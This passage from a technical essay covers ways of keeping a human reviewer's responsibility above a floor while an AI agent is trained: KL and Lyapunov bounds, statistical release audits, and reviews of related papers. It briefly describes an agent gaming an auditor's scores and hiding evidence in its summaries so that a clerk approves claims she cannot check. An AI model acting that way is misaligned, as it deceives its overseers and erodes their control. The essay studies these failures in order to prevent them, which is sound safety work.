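*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how an AI adviser can take control away from the person it advises, uses a simpler bound with the same difficulty. If two processes start in the same place and their chances of each action and next situation never differ by more than κ in total variation, their total values differ by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this bound limits the fall in average responsibility to 0.1 only if κ is at most 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.000002 at every step would ensure that, whereas 0.02 was enough for a single decision. The paper stresses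 that a small influence at each step can add up to a large total loss over a long horizon.

Such worst cases are probably rare, and CPO's prediction may be accurate enough in practice. But a developer can't cite the KL limit alone as evidence that the programmer is still in control after two hundred commands.

#### Lyapunov methods

*Lyapunov methods* replace the small-step argument with a budget for each situation. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, cites work by Chow and colleagues from 2018 as the example in reinforcement learning. Let the *shortfall* of a decision be 1 minus its responsibility score. A Lyapunov function L(x) assigns to every situation x the largest expected shortfall that the policy may still run up from there. The policy has to satisfy

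$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-s(x,a)+\gamma L(x')\,\big] \le L(x)$$

in every situation, where x′ is the situation that follows. In words, the expected shortfall now plus the expected budget afterwards must fit into the current budget. Applying the condition again at each later step shows that the whole task stays within the budget of its starting point.

In a task of three commands with no discounting and an average responsibility floor of 0.6, the total budget is 3 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2. If the first command has an expected shortfall of 0.5, that leaves 0.7, so the command may lead only to situations whose budgets average 0.7 or less. If it would leave half-finished edits with a budget of 0.9, it isn't allowed, even if the programmer would approve it.

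A developer can construct L from a policy that already meets the floor by distributing that policy's spare budget over the situations. The new policy can then differ a great deal from the old one, as long as it passes the test in every situation. The guarantee depends on predicting both the next situation and how carefully the programmer will check it. In large systems, neural networks make those predictions, and their errors weaken the guarantee.

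### A check before each release

Because the theoretical guarantees are loose, the shop should also measure responsibility directly before it releases a new version:

1. Train a candidate while the current version stays in use.
2. Send the candidate a small random share of complaints, so that the clerk reviews its real proposals.
3. Have an auditor score a random sample of those decisions.
4. Release the candidate only if the average score minus a safety margin is at least the floor. Otherwise keep the current version.

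The clerk has to take part, because her old decisions don't show how she will react to new proposals. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where α is the accepted chance of error. With 500 audited decisions and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.055. A candidate therefore needs an average of at least 0.355 to pass a floor of 0.3.

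The more candidates a shop tests, the more likely it is to approve a bad one by chance. If it tests 20 updates and wants 95% confidence that it never approves one below the floor, it can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error, which raises the margin to 0.077. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, it can allow the kth test an error of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), since these values never add up to more than 0.05. The margin for the twentieth test is then 0.095. In both cases, the shop needs fresh decisions for each test.

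At fifty complaints a day, 500 decisions take at least ten days to collect, and longer if the candidate handles only part of the queue. The KL bound can reduce the number of audits. If the last audit showed a responsibility of at least 0.45 after subtracting the margin, the shop is at least 0.15 above the floor. It can then make three updates before it has to audit again, each with a KL divergence of 0.005, which lowers responsibility by at most 0.05. This assumes that the clerk hasn't changed in the meantime.

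The auditor's scores should stay separate from those used in training. Otherwise the agent might learn to raise the auditor's scores by making proposals that get the clerk to open the order history without helping her notice anything in it.

#### Exact tests

If the auditor gives only scores of 0 or 1, an exact binomial test is more sensitive than Hoeffding's inequality. With a floor of 0.3 and 500 decisions, about 168 scores of 1 are enough to pass the binomial test, compared with 178 under Hoeffding's inequality.

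Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use exact tests to decide which AI answers an organisation can release without human review. One program writes an answer and another scores it. If the score passes a threshold within a set number of attempts, the system releases the answer. Otherwise an expert does the task. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that the system would have released. The method tests every combination of threshold and number of attempts, corrects for testing so many, and selects the passing combination that appears to automate the most work. The error rate among released answers then stays below the organisation's tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence.

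On questions about financial reports, with an error tolerance of 5%, the share of tasks that the method automated rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts judged more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%. Cho and Sun also prove that the number of judgments must grow with the inverse square of the quality margin, which is the distance between a rule's true error rate and the tolerance. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many judgments, and no way of choosing which answers to judge can avoid this.

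The guarantee assumes that both programs stay fixed, so a shop that retrains its agent has to collect new judgments. It protects the quality of escalation, meaning the choice of which cases a person doesn't need to see, but doesn't show how carefully the person judges the cases that reach her.

### What published systems have bounded

No published training run appears to keep a human reviewer's responsibility above a floor, although a limited search of research papers could have missed one. The closest work usually limits how many cases the human gets or how much authority each AI system has.

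#### The human's share of the cases

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to keeping human responsibility above a floor during training. It trains a policy that decides whether an AI classifier or a person should label each image in a series. The policy maximises accuracy while keeping the person's share of the images between a lower and an upper limit. Each limit has its own multiplier, which rises when the person's share violates that limit. In one setting, limits of 55% and 65% leave about 40% of the images to the AI.

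The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with every image she labels. The policy tracks her workload and can save her for harder cases. It was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the person the same share of the images, and it also worked for simulated people with fatigue patterns that weren't in its training.

For the shop, this method could ensure that the clerk receives at least 55 of every 100 refund cases. But the constraint would still hold if she approved all 55 without reading them. The reward for accuracy discourages the policy from sending cases to a tired clerk, but the lower limit may force it to send them anyway. The simulation also did not include persuasive proposals, because the person labelled the images herself.

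*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses the interface to control how much of the decision is left to the person. An AI agent ranks the possible actions, and the person chooses from a shortlist. One setting determines how much choice the person has, from every possible action down to only the top-ranked one. A shop could use such a setting to guarantee that its clerk always has several options. However, the designer chooses the setting, and the number of options doesn't show how much thought the clerk gives them.

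*BEE* (2026) builds a constraint from people's corrections of a robot. The policy has to stay close to the corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom to pursue reward where they vary. This preserves people's influence on the robot's behavior, but it involves no measure of responsibility.

#### Limits on the authority of AI agents

*Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) limits how often a system can choose the same one of seven AI agents in simulated financial tasks. Instead of a multiplier, it uses *projection*, in which the program moves the policy after every update to the nearest one that satisfies the limits. In the refund example, projection would raise the share of careful proposals back to 50% whenever training pushed it lower. Projection works only if the program can calculate which policies are allowed, which is easy for a share of selections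 but not for a clerk's attention.

The limits had a modest effect. In fraud detection, the final probability of the most likely agent was 0.942 with the limits and 1.000 without them. In payment monitoring, it was 0.950 with them and 0.985 without. In financial reporting, the limits made no difference. Average reward barely changed in any of the three. The experiments used a perfect evaluator, artificial rewards and no human reviewer.

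Sun's framework limits delegated authority in each case, which a floor on the average does not do. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how much of a decision the system delegates, and at 0 a person keeps full control. In the planned medical test, an α above 0.70 counts as unsafe for severely ill patients. If α exceeds the maximum for a situation, the program lowers it to that maximum.

Sun also calculates how accountability spreads along a chain of agents. If a person delegates 0.7 of her authority to one agent, which delegates half of that to another, each agent has a weight of 0.35. Sun claims to prove that these weights always add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.7, and in general they add up to the first degree of delegation. A natural fix is to assign the missing 0.3 to the person at the start of the chain. Capping the first delegation would then set a floor for her share, though that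 share describes only the authority she has on paper. Sun's own theorem sets an upper limit on any single agent's accountability, and the paper contains no experimental results yet.

#### Responsibility in driving and shared budgets

In research on driving, "responsibility" usually means how much each vehicle does to avoid a collision. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) infers each vehicle's share from recorded behaviour. This is difficult because a driver who slows down may have wanted to slow down anyway.

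*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) goes further and trains on such a measure. Its simulated vehicles merge onto a motorway, and each has its own limit on expected risk. If a vehicle causes more risk than a safe reference policy would, it has to reduce its risk by more, as far as a small policy update allows. In dense traffic, the success rate was 66% higher and the crash rate 56% lower than with the best competing methods. People drive some of the simulated cars, but the method treats these drivers as part of the environment and doesn't assign them a share of responsibility that training could protect.

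Cao and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean each agent's share of a common penalty. A larger share puts more pressure on an agent to change its behaviour, whereas a responsibility floor is meant to preserve a person's influence. In one test, three buildings draw electricity under a joint limit. A single multiplier sets the size of the penalty, and the program learns how to divide it. Two buildings that were cooling too much received larger shares and cooled less. Across four tasks with between 3 and 400 agents, learning the shares improved the agents' combined reward by up to 29%.

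#### Combining reward with responsibility

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines expected reward and a degree of responsibility in one objective. It divides responsibility for a bad outcome using the *Shapley value*, which averages, over all the orders in which the participants could join, how much each one adds to the chance of the outcome. Anyone who hasn't joined yet acts to prevent the outcome.

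In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The first car's degree is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. The degrees add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

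Applying the measure to an approval gives a result that the paper doesn't contain. Suppose the agent proposes paying a false claim and the clerk approves it unread, although she would have caught it with probability c if she had checked. Refusing every claim isn't an option. Without her approval, the best she could do leaves a chance of 1 − c that the claim gets paid. If the agent hadn't proposed it, nothing would have been paid. The degrees are

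$$\text{clerk: } \tfrac12 c, \qquad \text{agent: } \tfrac12(1-c)+\tfrac12 = 1-\tfrac12 c.$$

If her screen shows enough that she could catch 80% of false claims, her degree of responsibility is 0.4. If the agent's summary leaves out so much that she could catch only 20%, her degree falls to 0.1. A floor of 0.3 would require that she be able to catch at least 60%, so the agent couldn't meet it by hiding evidence. The measure still doesn't require her to look at the screen, because it describes what she could have prevented.

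Mu and Najib show how to compute stable combinations of strategies in which each participant weighs reward against responsibility. They use formal verification, a mathematical analysis of a fully specified model, rather than training. Participants in their framework also try to reduce their responsibility for bad outcomes. A clerk with that objective might approve less and check more, or might avoid responsibility by looking for another job.
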